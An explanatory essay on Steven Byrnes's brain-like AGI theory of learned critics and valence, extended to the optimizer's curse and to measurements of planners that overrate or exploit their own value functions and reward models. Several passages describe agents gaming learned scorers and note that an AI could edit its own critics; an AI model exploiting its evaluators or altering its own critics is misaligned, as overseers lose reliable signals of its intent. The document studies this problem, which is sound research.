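# Agents that choose their thoughts to please their own learned critics

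## A planner, its learned critics and the signals that train them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical signal, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Many such agents also have a part called a critic, which learns to predict the reward so that the agent can judge a plan before carrying it out. A problem arises when the critic judges the agent's own thoughts, because the agent chooses what to think about and which features of a plan to dwell on, and those choices change the critic's output. Over time, the agent can drift towards thoughts that score well but aren't good plans. People do something similar when they reason towards the conclusion they hoped for, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

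Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out a detailed account of an agent of this kind. He offers it as a theory of the human brain and as a guide to "brain-like AGI", artificial general intelligence that learns by the same principles as the brain. The account, which is still a hypothesis, first appeared as a series of posts in 2022. Byrnes has since changed it a good deal, most recently in 2026, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists the main changes.

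### One thought, from proposal to verdict

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part has to learn everything it does. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, to a learning subsystem. Its outputs are useless early in life and become useful with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which resembles the rulebook in tax software. One rule produces goosebumps in response to cold, and another sets the response to the taste of rich food. Some rules, the innate drives, issue reward or punishment, and one of these makes pain bad.

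The rulebook is seriously limited because its rules come from the genome, which cannot refer to anything a person learns after birth. The concepts of debt, popularity and soy sauce are patterns in the cortex, stored in different neurons in each person, so evolution could not wire a rule to them. Yet the thought of a debt can upset someone. Byrnes uses critics to explain how learned ideas affect the hard-wired machinery.

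A person sitting downstairs feels cold and thinks, "I'll go up and put on my sweater." The thought comes from the thought generator, which is roughly the cortex. A "thought" here is whatever the person has in mind at a given moment, such as a plan, a memory, a perception or an idea. Thoughts are built from concepts in the world model, the person's learned model of themselves and their surroundings, which improves by predicting upcoming sensory input. This limits which thoughts the generator can produce, but still leaves it many to choose from. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but can't think that they are seeing one.

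The critics then score the thought. Byrnes calls them thought assessors and supposes that there are hundreds or thousands. Each takes the current thought and forecasts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, a release of cortisol, goosebumps or tears. Thinking "I'm about to eat candy" is enough to raise the forecast of sweetness, even if nothing has changed outside the head. One critic forecasts the overall verdict, which Byrnes calls valence.

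The steering subsystem combines the readings with signals it senses directly, such as pain and hunger, and computes the actual valence. If the result is positive, the thought persists, grows stronger and may trigger movement. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the generator produces another, partly at random. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes compares this to a swimming bacterium, which keeps going in the same direction while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a new one.

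During the half-minute on the stairs, the steering subsystem has no direct evidence that anything good is happening, so it uses the valence critic's forecast as the value, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch provide that evidence, and the steering subsystem overrides the forecast with its own value, which is ground truth for the critic.

Rival plans mostly go through this process one after another. Someone might think of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, and either switch to the second plan or return to the first. Byrnes argues that each thought occupies so much of the cortex that two cannot be present at once. He cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats imagining one route and then the other at a fork in a maze.

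The critics evaluate thoughts rather than actions, so an action has no valence of its own. In Byrnes's gym example, "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may be appealing and "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" may not be, though the trip is the same. Each framing focuses on some features of the plan and leaves out others. An agent that can choose between framings can change the critics' evaluation without changing the plan.

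### The first bite of cake

Byrnes once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, and has wanted another ever since. As he raised the fork, his critics predicted something mildly pleasant. He would have said the cake was going to be very good if asked, but that knowledge was in his world model, and the critics learn from a different source. When he took the bite, taste signals went both to his cortex, where they became part of his thought, and to his brainstem, where hard-wired circuits responded with salivation, hormones and a strongly positive valence. The critics' predictions had been too low, so when the steering subsystem sent back the actual values, each critic adjusted its connections to predict more accurately next time.

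The critics adjusted their response to the concepts active at that moment. One of these was "myself eating prinsesstårta", so it became linked to sweetness and to positive valence. Byrnes calls this process credit assignment, and his first approximation to its rule is that whatever thought is active gets the credit. The rule is automatic and sometimes credits the wrong thing. He retells a story of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and found out that evening that she was coming down with flu. The wiring also restricts which links can form. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they do not learn to feel sick at a sound or freeze at a taste. Byrnes suggests that the critic for nausea may receive input about tastes and none about sounds.

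The cake was in his mouth when the critics learned about it, and a planner needs them to respond a week earlier. In Byrnes's toy model, a critic gives a reading $c(t)$ at time $t$, and learning moves that reading towards the value of a supervisory signal $s$ a fraction of a second later. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, the error to reduce is

$$s(t+0.3) - c(t).$$

When the steering subsystem has evidence, it sets $s$ to a value $R$ that it computes from that evidence. Otherwise, it sets $s$ to the critic's current reading, and the critic learns to match its own slightly later and better-informed output. The critic's readings stabilize only when they predict the next $R$, however far in the future it comes (or its average, if chance is involved). This is a version of temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique.

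On its own, the technique would be far too slow, because each attempt would move information back by only 0.3 seconds. Learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million holidays. Byrnes answers that concepts can stay active over time. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first mouthful, so a single lunch may be enough to link the pleasure to the plan.

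The critics thus come to score even the plan to eat cake highly. Idle thoughts of cake are often followed by thoughts about how to get some, then by a decision, and then by eating it. The critics learn this pattern and score each stage somewhat higher than the one before. A thought closer to eating the cake therefore replaces a vaguer one, until the person phones the bakery.

Byrnes admits that this last step is not rigorous, and a reader found a weakness in it. Vividly picturing a slice of cake surely activates the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine does, yet looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes came to think his earlier wording was dubious and rewrote it in January 2026. He now takes no firm position on what separates musing from planning in the brain. He claims only that some signal must separate them, since people can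 tell which they are doing, and that the critics will learn to use this signal because it predicts good outcomes. Fantasy still has some value, partly because it sometimes turns into a plan and partly because a pleasant thought can trigger reward by itself. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the critics' verdict depend on how well they have learned to tell musing from planning.

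### One critic or many

Engineers will recognise the outline of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic, trained on past rewards, predicts how well it will turn out. Byrnes's thought generator is the actor and the world model rolled into one, and his valence critic is the critic. He departs from the textbooks on what the critic predicts. Theirs estimates the whole stream of future rewards,

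$$V = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

on average, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. His forecasts only the next override. He finds the second closer to experience, because forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe does not seem twice as bad afterwards as twenty. He holds this view loosely and doubts that much depends on it.

A program that learns to play an Atari game gets its reward from the score on the screen, but in Byrnes's model, the reward depends partly on what the agent is thinking. For example, someone lying alone in bed can remember something funny, laugh, and so get a positive reward.

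The other departure is the number of critics. A single critic would give only one overall score for a plan, whereas a bank of critics gives the steering subsystem separate scores for different aspects of the plan, which its fixed rules can use. Suppose Byrnes wants to order the cake for next week but feels sick today. The valence critic gives the plan a high score. Another critic forecasts eating, and during nausea a hard-wired rule counts eating as bad, so the phone call feels faintly disgusting. He may order the cake anyway because the valence score is high enough. Or he may reframe the choice by thinking of himself as a person with foresight who makes sensible decisions, which is a different thought that gets different scores and, in this case, serves him well.

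Byrnes believes that most of the specialised critics matter only in the last seconds before an event, and that long-range planning depends mostly on valence. In rodents it may depend on valence alone, though he thinks the other critics contribute something in people.

The designer of an artificial agent could decide which critics to include. There might be one for each drive, say curiosity and a drive to follow norms, and the fixed part could combine their readings by a formula as plain as a weighted average:

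$$V = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

Changing a weight would immediately change which long-term plans appealed to the agent. The separate readings, if accurate, would also give human overseers a rough idea of why a plan appealed to it.

### Different training signals

The thought generator and the critics learn from different signals, so they can work against each other. The generator learns to favour thoughts that receive positive valence, within the limits the world model sets, while each critic learns to forecast one signal accurately, whether or not the forecast is welcome.

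Byrnes illustrates this with a time when a boss yelled at him and he cried, though he very much did not want to. The critic that forecasts crying had learned which situations call for tears, and this was one of them. His wish to stay composed had never been part of that critic's training, so the wish could not simply switch the forecast off.

He does have some influence over it, because he can bring on tears, at least a little, by picturing kittens shivering in the cold rain. This gives the critic an input it already responds to, without changing the critic's settings. Valence can be influenced in the same way. The generator learns to produce whatever thoughts have scored well, whether they did so because the plan was good or because the critics misjudge thoughts of that type. Byrnes therefore describes the relationship as adversarial, because a search for thoughts that raise the score is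 also a search for thoughts that distort how it is calculated. He infers that evolution would have kept credit assignment out of direct voluntary control, which seems to him to fit his introspection.

"Adversarial" describes the training here. Byrnes warns against picturing two agents in a struggle, because the learning subsystem cannot sustain a thought without a favourable evaluation, and the steering subsystem has no understanding of the world and no plans. He prefers to picture two gears in one machine. His stories about tears are one man's introspection and don't show how large the distortion is, but the training signals are enough to show that it can occur.

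### How much of this is conjecture

Nearly all of this is unproven as a theory of the brain. Byrnes presents his picture of motivation as what he currently believes and says he has no decisive proof. He also says he worked through the toy model in his head without simulating it. In 2024 he deleted a passage on dopamine and the loops between cortex and basal ganglia because most of it was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes, who thinks it does, counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as broadly on his side. He lists most evolutionary psychologists as disagreeing, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. If they are right, the genome could attach some drives directly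 to inborn concepts, and the brain would rely less on learned critics.

A scientist sympathetic to the theory, writing in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details" and collects some evidence in its favour. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the steering subsystem held a large stock of special-purpose rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning, which fits the idea of many critics with separate training signals. The closest example of a reward computed inside the head comes from songbirds. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the remembered song of a tutor, and the error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. None of these findings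 tests whether a critic evaluates plans in the way Byrnes describes.

The problem of thoughts that please the critics can arise in any agent that generates candidate plans, scores its own representation of each one with a learned predictor, and keeps the plans that score well. An engineer could build such an agent without relying on the full theory or settling anything about the hypothalamus, and Byrnes points out that any actor-critic system could have several critics. Such an agent would not automatically have the safeguards that humans have. An AI with access to its own code might adjust its critics directly, which a person cannot do.

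Researchers disagree about whether future AI will have this design. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from brain-like, model-based reinforcement learning and doubts that large language models will reach it. Asterisk notes that many AI researchers think sufficiently large language models may not need this architecture, in which case we could learn little about AI safety from his model of the brain.

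## Why the thought that wins tends to be overrated

A critic can be right on average and still overrate the thought the agent ends up with. This happens because the critic makes mistakes and the agent keeps whatever scores well, even if no part of the agent seeks a flattering answer.

Suppose the agent considers $n$ thoughts, and the critic's reading for thought $i$ is

$$c_i = v_i + e_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the true value of the thought, meaning how well things would go if the agent acted on it, and $e_i$ is the critic's error. The errors average zero, so the critic has no bias for or against any particular thought. The agent keeps the thought with the highest reading. A thought can get the highest reading because it is good or because the critic overrated it, and usually both contribute.

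In the simplest case, all the thoughts are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The winner is then the thought with the largest error, and the critic overrates it on average by $1.54s$ with ten thoughts, $2.51s$ with a hundred and $3.24s$ with a thousand. The overestimate is already substantial with ten thoughts, but it grows slowly, only about doubling when there are a hundred times as many.

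Byrnes's agent mostly considers thoughts one at a time and drops those with negative valence, instead of comparing ten and picking the best. The thought it keeps still tends to be overrated. Suppose every plan the agent can think of is bad, with a true value of $-s$, and the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own, so it uses the critic's reading as the valence. About one reading in six will still be positive. The agent will settle on a plan after about six attempts, and the critic will have overrated that plan by about $1.5s$.

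Thoughts usually do differ in quality, and then some of the winner's lead is real. Let the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $t$, independently of the errors. If $m_n$ stands for the multipliers above (1.54, 2.51 and 3.24), the winner's reading exceeds the average reading by

$$m_n\sqrt{t^2+s^2},$$

and the fraction of this lead that reflects true value is

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

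When the true values vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of ten thoughts then scores $2.18s$ above average but is only $1.09s$ better. The highest-scoring of a thousand scores $4.58s$ above average but is only $2.29s$ better. So a longer search finds better thoughts, but the critic also overrates them by more.

The agent in this example is right to keep the winner, because the highest score still marks the best bet. It goes wrong only if it takes that score at face value, for instance when deciding whether the plan is worth carrying out. The choice itself can go wrong when the critic judges some thoughts less reliably than others. For example, an agent might compare ten familiar plans, which its critic scores with a standard error of 1, with ten fanciful ones, which it scores with a standard error of 3. Even if every fanciful plan is worse than every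 familiar one by 1, a fanciful plan will win almost nine times in ten, because the critic makes its largest errors on those plans.

### Several framings of one plan

Now suppose that the ten thoughts are ten ways of thinking about the same trip to the gym, and that the person will do exactly the same things whichever of them wins. The true value no longer depends on $i$, so

$$\max_i c_i = v + \max_i e_i.$$

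Here the whole increase in the critic's score is error, because every framing describes the same gym. Half of the increase was real when the agent chose among plans whose true values varied as much as the critic's errors. The person could try a thousand framings and find a very attractive one, but the gym would still be loud and cold.

The figure of $1.54s$ for ten thoughts is probably too high for framings, because it assumes independent errors. Ten descriptions of one trip share many concepts, so a critic that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others in the same direction. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, make the relevant point about robots that score candidate plans: an error common to all the candidates has no effect on which one wins, and only the spread of the errors matters. If each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the overestimate due to selection shrinks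 by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to $0.77s$ for ten framings. It is still entirely error. (A mistake common to all the framings remains as well, but choosing among them did not cause it.)

This depends on the actions staying the same. If one framing leads the person to train harder, it describes a different plan with a different value. A framing can also affect whether the person goes at all, and going may well be better than staying at home. That benefit would come from carrying out the plan, and it wouldn't make the attractive framing accurate.

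The one exception is that some framings are better informed than others. Say the critic gives "going to the gym" a reading of 0, which is correct on average across all evenings. A more detailed thought includes how crowded the gym is tonight. The critic gives this thought $+1$ on quiet evenings and $-1$ on crowded ones, which are equally common, and these readings are correct every time. On a quiet evening, the detailed framing wins, and the reading becomes more accurate as it rises from 0 to 1.

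On a crowded evening, however, the vague framing wins with a reading of 0, although the true value is $-1$. Over many evenings, the winning reading is too high by 0.5 on average, even though neither framing is biased on its own. The agent would do better to use the detailed framing every time, because keeping the higher reading means using the extra information only when it is favorable.

### The optimizer's curse

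People who analyse business decisions found the same problem. They estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate, which tends to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of their examples, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average.

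Smith and Winkler also moved the options' true values apart to see how quickly the problem would fade. Their original figures understated the problem because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007. With a gap of one standard deviation between the true values, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of three, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The curse therefore largely disappears when one option is clearly better than the others.

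Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: treat each estimate as noisy evidence and pull it towards the value one would have expected before the analysis. In the normal example above, with an average true value of $\mu$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}(c_i-\mu).$$

If the critic is equally noisy about every thought, the adjustment lowers the winner's score without changing which thought wins. If it is noisier about some thoughts, such as fanciful plans, their scores shrink more and they lose their unfair advantage. The formula requires knowing $s$ and $t$, but an agent may not know how unreliable its own critics are.

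In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) emphasises that the decisions may be perfectly good even though the estimates of their value are wrong. In 2007, he and two colleagues had independently published a similar result for decision trees in which a person faces an uncertain event, makes a choice, and then faces more uncertainty. To value the whole tree, an analyst picks the best option in each situation and then averages over the situations. Picking the best option favours overestimates, and these errors go into the average, so the tree as a whole looks too valuable. Gelman also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

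### How the error gets into the critic itself

Reinforcement learning researchers found the problem more than a decade before it had that name. Their version was worse because an agent's value function can learn the overestimate.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method that estimates the value $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $x'$, the method updates the estimate towards

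$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a').$$

The maximum picks the largest estimate, errors included. Thrun and Schwartz worked out the consequence for $n$ equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The target is then too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions and $\gamma$ close to 1, that is about two-thirds of the largest possible error. The excess becomes part of the estimate for $x$, which is then used to update the estimates for states that lead to $x$. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal worth 1, one of their neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more.

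They expected the effect to be strong in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and weak in board games, where few moves are. This matches Smith and Winkler's finding about gaps between options.

Byrnes's valence critic is open to a similar error, although its learning rule contains no explicit maximum. Between overrides, the critic learns from its own slightly later reading, and by then the agent may have replaced the original thought with one that scored higher. If that score was too high, the critic will learn to overrate the original thought as well, until ground truth corrects it. This is an untested inference from his toy model.

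Engineers have tried to stop the feedback by separating the choice from the evaluation. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) uses two value functions, one to pick the best action and the other to score it. If an action wins because of an error in one function, there is no reason to expect the other to overrate it too. The method sometimes underestimates an action's value instead. Double DQN, a version for deep neural networks, scores the action with an older copy of the network that picks it, so the two sets of errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the protection this gives against overestimation as only partial.

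TD3, an actor-critic algorithm from 2018, takes a blunter approach by training two critics and learning from whichever gives the lower estimate. Using the lower estimate has since become a standard technique, according to Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Measurements in planners that search

The engineered systems closest to Byrnes's agent predict the consequences of many possible action sequences and use a learned value function to evaluate where each one leads. One of the best known is TD-MPC2, which controls simulated bodies. It uses its world model to predict three steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the value function to estimate all later rewards.

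In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of TD-MPC2's value function with the returns its learned policy earned over 100 episodes. The policy proposes actions quickly, without search, and the value function is supposed to predict its return. The estimate was 15 per cent too high for a one-legged hopper with four controls, and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746 per cent too high on a sliding task and 2,159 per cent too high on running, where it was more than twenty times the true return.

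Selection among random errors could hardly produce numbers like these by itself, because the overestimate it causes grows so slowly with the number of candidates. Lin and colleagues also blame a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy. The planner chooses the body's actions, which determine what data the system collects, but the value function has to evaluate the learned policy, which would often act differently. The data contain little about those other actions, so errors in their estimated values go uncorrected and spread through the updates.

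Their remedy, which took fewer than ten lines of code, keeps the learned policy close to the actions the planner has taken. It brought the estimates much closer to the true returns. The average score across 14 humanoid tasks more than doubled, but the gain across seven dog and humanoid tasks from another suite was slight. In two tests, a policy that only imitated the planner performed almost as well, which supports their view that unfamiliar actions were the main problem.

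Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q, an agent that learns a world model but normally uses it only to form representations. They then compared the agent's value estimates with the returns it actually earned while searching. Search caused overestimation in nearly every environment. On Gym, a set of five standard tasks where a score of 1 matches TD3, search lowered the average score from 1.46 to 0.67. Search helped on only one of the five tasks, which was also the one with the least overestimation.

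MR.Q's world model made predictions about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which generally gained from the same search, though on a different set of tasks. Chang and colleagues therefore changed the critics instead of the world model. They trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in learning and in judging imagined futures. With a few smaller changes, this raised the Gym score to 1.54. Going back to two value functions lowered the score by 0.63, so the extra pessimism accounted for most of the improvement. On humanoids with hands, the new agent scored 0.58, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q without search. On the DeepMind Control Suite, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.84 for MR.Q without search, so search didn't help there even with the overestimation reduced.

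Bakshi and Bose's experiments isolate the critic more cleanly. Their planner ran on the true simulator, so it never mispredicted the results of an action, and any failure came from the scorer. The scorer was a reward model rather than a value function, trained on comparisons in which a person or a simulated rater judged which of two clips showed better behaviour. At each step, the planner tried 256 variations on a plan from a policy that copied demonstrations. The experimenters could make it average the variations fairly evenly or put nearly all the weight on those with the top scores, which they call hard search.

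One task was to open a drawer with a robot arm. The copied policy opened it every time and earned an average return of 898. Hard search with a perfect scorer raised the average to 1,090. With a scorer trained on 300 comparisons by one person, hard search lowered the average to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Yet this scorer agreed with 97 per cent of the human judgements held back to test it, the highest rate of any trained scorer.

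The person could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs, and Bakshi and Bose traced much of the failure to these. When they ordered every pair by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened the drawer, even when those pairs were ordered correctly. A planner near a good solution spends its time comparing plans that differ only slightly, so small errors decide which plan wins.

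The usual accuracy test misses this because it uses held-out comparisons from the same labelled data instead of the planner's candidates. A scorer for a drawer task, trained on 500 simulated comparisons, was right about 88 per cent of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Bakshi and Bose prove that, when only the spread of the errors is known, search can be guaranteed to give some gain only if this correlation is positive. On a window-opening task, where the scorer ranked the candidates well, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392.

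Bakshi and Bose also checked whether the scorer still rated the results highly. With the simulated comparisons, its estimate of what the robot had done rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the arm had found positions the scorer overrated. With the human comparisons, the estimate fell along with the true return. They interpret this as the optimizer's curse at every step, though they have not proved it. On this reading, the planner chooses a plan that is overrated, rates it lower when it checks again, and replaces it with another overrated plan.

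Of the remedies tested, new labels on the planner's own attempts helped most. When half of the 500 simulated comparisons came from those attempts, hard search earned 834 instead of 504.

The planners so far mostly sample candidates and favour the best. An agent can also take one candidate and keep adjusting it in whichever direction improves the reading. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their critic was a world model that predicted how far from the goal a plan would leave the robot, so a lower number was better. They write the predicted distance for plan $a$ as the true one minus the model's optimism, $\epsilon(a)$. A step that lowers the prediction then follows

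$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

The first term on the right improves the plan, and the second makes the model more wrong about it. In the experiment, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after ten steps but was 23.4 after ninety. Meanwhile, the predicted error kept falling, and the optimism almost doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then had the same model judge plans from different sources, eight at a time. Among plans produced by long gradient searches, it identified the best one 12 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and its average optimism was 17.4. Among action sequences recorded during training, it identified the best one 27 per cent of the time, with an optimism of 1.9. The model could still tell better plans from worse ones if nobody had already optimised them against it.

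The recorded sequences often led somewhere other than the goal, so ranking them well was not enough. Liu and colleagues trained a separate generator to propose plans that suited the goal and used the world model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no gradient steps, the true error fell to 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested.

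## How an agent learns to steer its attention towards welcome thoughts

The thought generator learns which thoughts score well, and it can predict where a line of thought is heading. Over time, it produces fewer of the thoughts that would have scored badly, including some that would have exposed a mistake. The overestimates described so far can arise even without this learning.

Byrnes uses a wallet to illustrate a limit to this in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023). Nobody keeps opening their wallet all day, expecting to find it full of cash. An empty wallet causes a prediction error in the world model, which corrects the belief whether or not the person likes the result.

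What a person wants affects where they look. Suppose someone would like to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't simply decide to believe it, but they can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the first 50, and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Their world model learns from this lopsided sample in the usual way, and they end up sincerely believing it.

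This can also happen without any such plan. Most people know from experience that if they read a good argument against one of their beliefs and take it seriously, they may start to doubt the belief. The doubt may be unwelcome because their friends would disapprove or they would have to admit a mistake. If so, the idea of reading the argument is already unappealing, and they probably won't read it.

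### Looking for success and looking for failure

Byrnes's most detailed example of this steering is brainstorming. Someone wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. They keep the end of the plan in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", while they search for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. Because they want this ending, it adds positive valence to every thought along the way, so they keep going.

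Now suppose the same person has designed a widget and tries to think of reasons it might fail. They have to hold in mind the ending "and then the widget will fail", which means embarrassment and a lot of extra work. That ending adds negative valence to every thought along the way, so they will probably avoid the exercise or give up at the first excuse.

The model assumes that a thought is made up of pieces, each with its own valence, and that the valence critic's reading for the whole thought is roughly a weighted average. If $g$ is the valence of the ending and $h$ is the valence of the beginning under consideration, then

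$$c \approx w_g g + w_h h.$$

A modest push in one direction can make a large difference over several steps. Suppose that without the ending, the readings would follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so half would be positive. An ending that raises every reading by one standard deviation makes 84 per cent of them positive, and one that lowers every reading by the same amount makes 16 per cent positive. If the readings are independent, the chance that five thoughts in a row all have positive readings is about 42 per cent in the first case and one in ten thousand in the second. These numbers are only an illustration, and a person can return to a question after dropping it, but they show how someone could examine the case for a plan at length and barely start on the case against it.

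Byrnes points out that organisations run training courses in finding flaws in plans, and often give the job to a separate "red team". The red team wants the plan to fail, so its members enjoy the search. The bias depends on what a person wants at the time, which may differ from their official goal. A small child told to pick up a bowl without help may pretend to be unable to, because failing would prove that the request was unreasonable.

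The weighted average has obvious counterexamples. A person can hate their enemies and love the thought of defeating them, though that thought contains the hated concept. The thought of avoiding traffic can be appealing too. Byrnes rewrote his answer to such cases in June 2026, in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. He now applies the average only to the critic's forecast, which innate drives can override, and he thinks such an override explains the pleasure of seeing an enemy lose. He suggests that avoiding traffic appeals to people because they mostly picture the clear road. He admits he hasn't worked out all the details.

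These exceptions also offer a way around the bias. Someone who can't bear to think about losing a war can think about how to win it, and an engineer can look for ways to make the widget sturdier. Framing the search this way keeps it pleasant, but it might miss a flaw that nobody has thought to guard against. Byrnes bases the brainstorming model on introspection and everyday observation, and he cites no experiment that tests it.

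### A good feeling as evidence

Valence influences beliefs by affecting what the agent thinks about. Byrnes proposes a second route, in which the world model receives valence as an input. People can sense hunger and the position of their limbs, and he thinks they sense valence in much the same way. The world model learns to predict valence and uses it, along with appearance and smell, to group things.

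Valence is part of the meaning of some concepts. For example, a plant or animal isn't a pest if nobody minds it. Valence also affects how people apply other concepts, though less openly. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone who dislikes Ahmed may find it hard to judge whether he is a talented dancer, because they associate "talented" with things they like. Psychologists call this use of a general impression to answer a specific question the halo effect, or the affect heuristic.

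Letting likes and dislikes influence a belief isn't always a mistake. Suppose Byrnes asks whether a fleep is a kind of floop, without explaining either word, and adds that he likes fleeps and dislikes floops. That is weak evidence that the answer is no. Good qualities often go together, and people learn their likes and dislikes from such patterns. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and that dislike would help them judge who was dangerous.

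A study by Finucane and colleagues (2000) shows how hard it is to measure the mistake. People tended to rate technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives as either beneficial and safe or useless and risky. When they read that a technology had large benefits, they tended to rate its risks lower. The researchers concluded that a general feeling about each technology guided both ratings. Byrnes accepts the data but suspects that some people took "How beneficial is it?" to mean "Is it good, all things considered?", which would mean that part of the effect comes from misunderstanding the question.

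Valence is useful evidence only if the agent hasn't interfered with it, and an agent interferes with it by choosing its own framings. Suppose an agent keeps the most attractive of ten framings of a plan. If its world model then treats the good feeling as a sign that the plan is sound, it counts the critic's error as a fact about the world. Expecting the plan to succeed would make the thought of it more attractive, which could raise the valence reading again. Byrnes doesn't describe this loop, but it follows from combining his second route with the effects of selection.

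### Changing one's own reactions on purpose

A person can also try to change how they feel about something. Picturing shivering kittens can bring on tears, but the effect stops when the person stops picturing them.

Coming to like something one dislikes is harder, because the critic has to change. Byrnes thinks it is possible with self-reflection and planning, if the person thinks the right thoughts at the right time. Timing matters because the thought active during a good feeling gets the credit for it. For example, someone who wants to enjoy running could deliberately think about the run while they feel pleased with themselves afterwards, so that the good feeling can attach to the run.

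The method can make a person's judgement better or worse. A smoker could use it to stop feeling uneasy about cigarettes. Byrnes recommends using it to make looking for flaws attractive, by building up good feelings about being someone who always asks why a plan might fail. The thought of being that person can then supply the positive valence that the thought "and then the widget will fail" takes away.

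### Cutting a train of thought short

Byrnes's agent drops a thought when its valence turns negative. In *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, Dayan and Huys (2008) simulated how this habit affects an agent's value estimates. They wanted to explain why drugs that raise serotonin levels relieve depression, although serotonin seems to be involved in predicting bad outcomes. They proposed that serotonin stops trains of thought that lead towards unpleasant outcomes.

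The simulated agent moves among 800 internal thoughts, half of which tend to lead to good endings and half to bad ones. Only the 200 endings have values of their own, 100 of them positive and 100 negative. Each internal thought links to three other thoughts and three endings of its own kind, plus one thought and one ending of the opposite kind, so good and bad are balanced overall.

When the agent reaches a thought $x$ with estimated value $V(x)$, it continues with probability

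$$p(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(x) \ge 0,\\ e^{\alpha V(x)} & \text{if } V(x) < 0. \end{cases}$$

Otherwise it stops and starts again from a random internal thought. The number $\alpha$ sets how readily it stops, and with $\alpha = 0$ it never does. If it continues to a new thought or ending $x'$, it updates its estimate by temporal difference learning:

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + 0.05\,\bigl[0.9\,V(x') - V(x)\bigr].$$

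In the version that Dayan and Huys mostly report, stopping leaves the estimate unchanged.

After 20,000 trains of thought with $\alpha = 0$, the estimates had no overall bias. With $\alpha = 20$, the agent still judged the good thoughts fairly accurately but underestimated how bad the bad ones were. This follows from the equations. All the estimates start at zero, and once one has fallen to $-0.1$, the agent continues from that thought only about 14 per cent of the time. At $-0.2$, it continues less than 2 per cent of the time, so it will take a very long time to learn that a thought's true value is $-0.4$.

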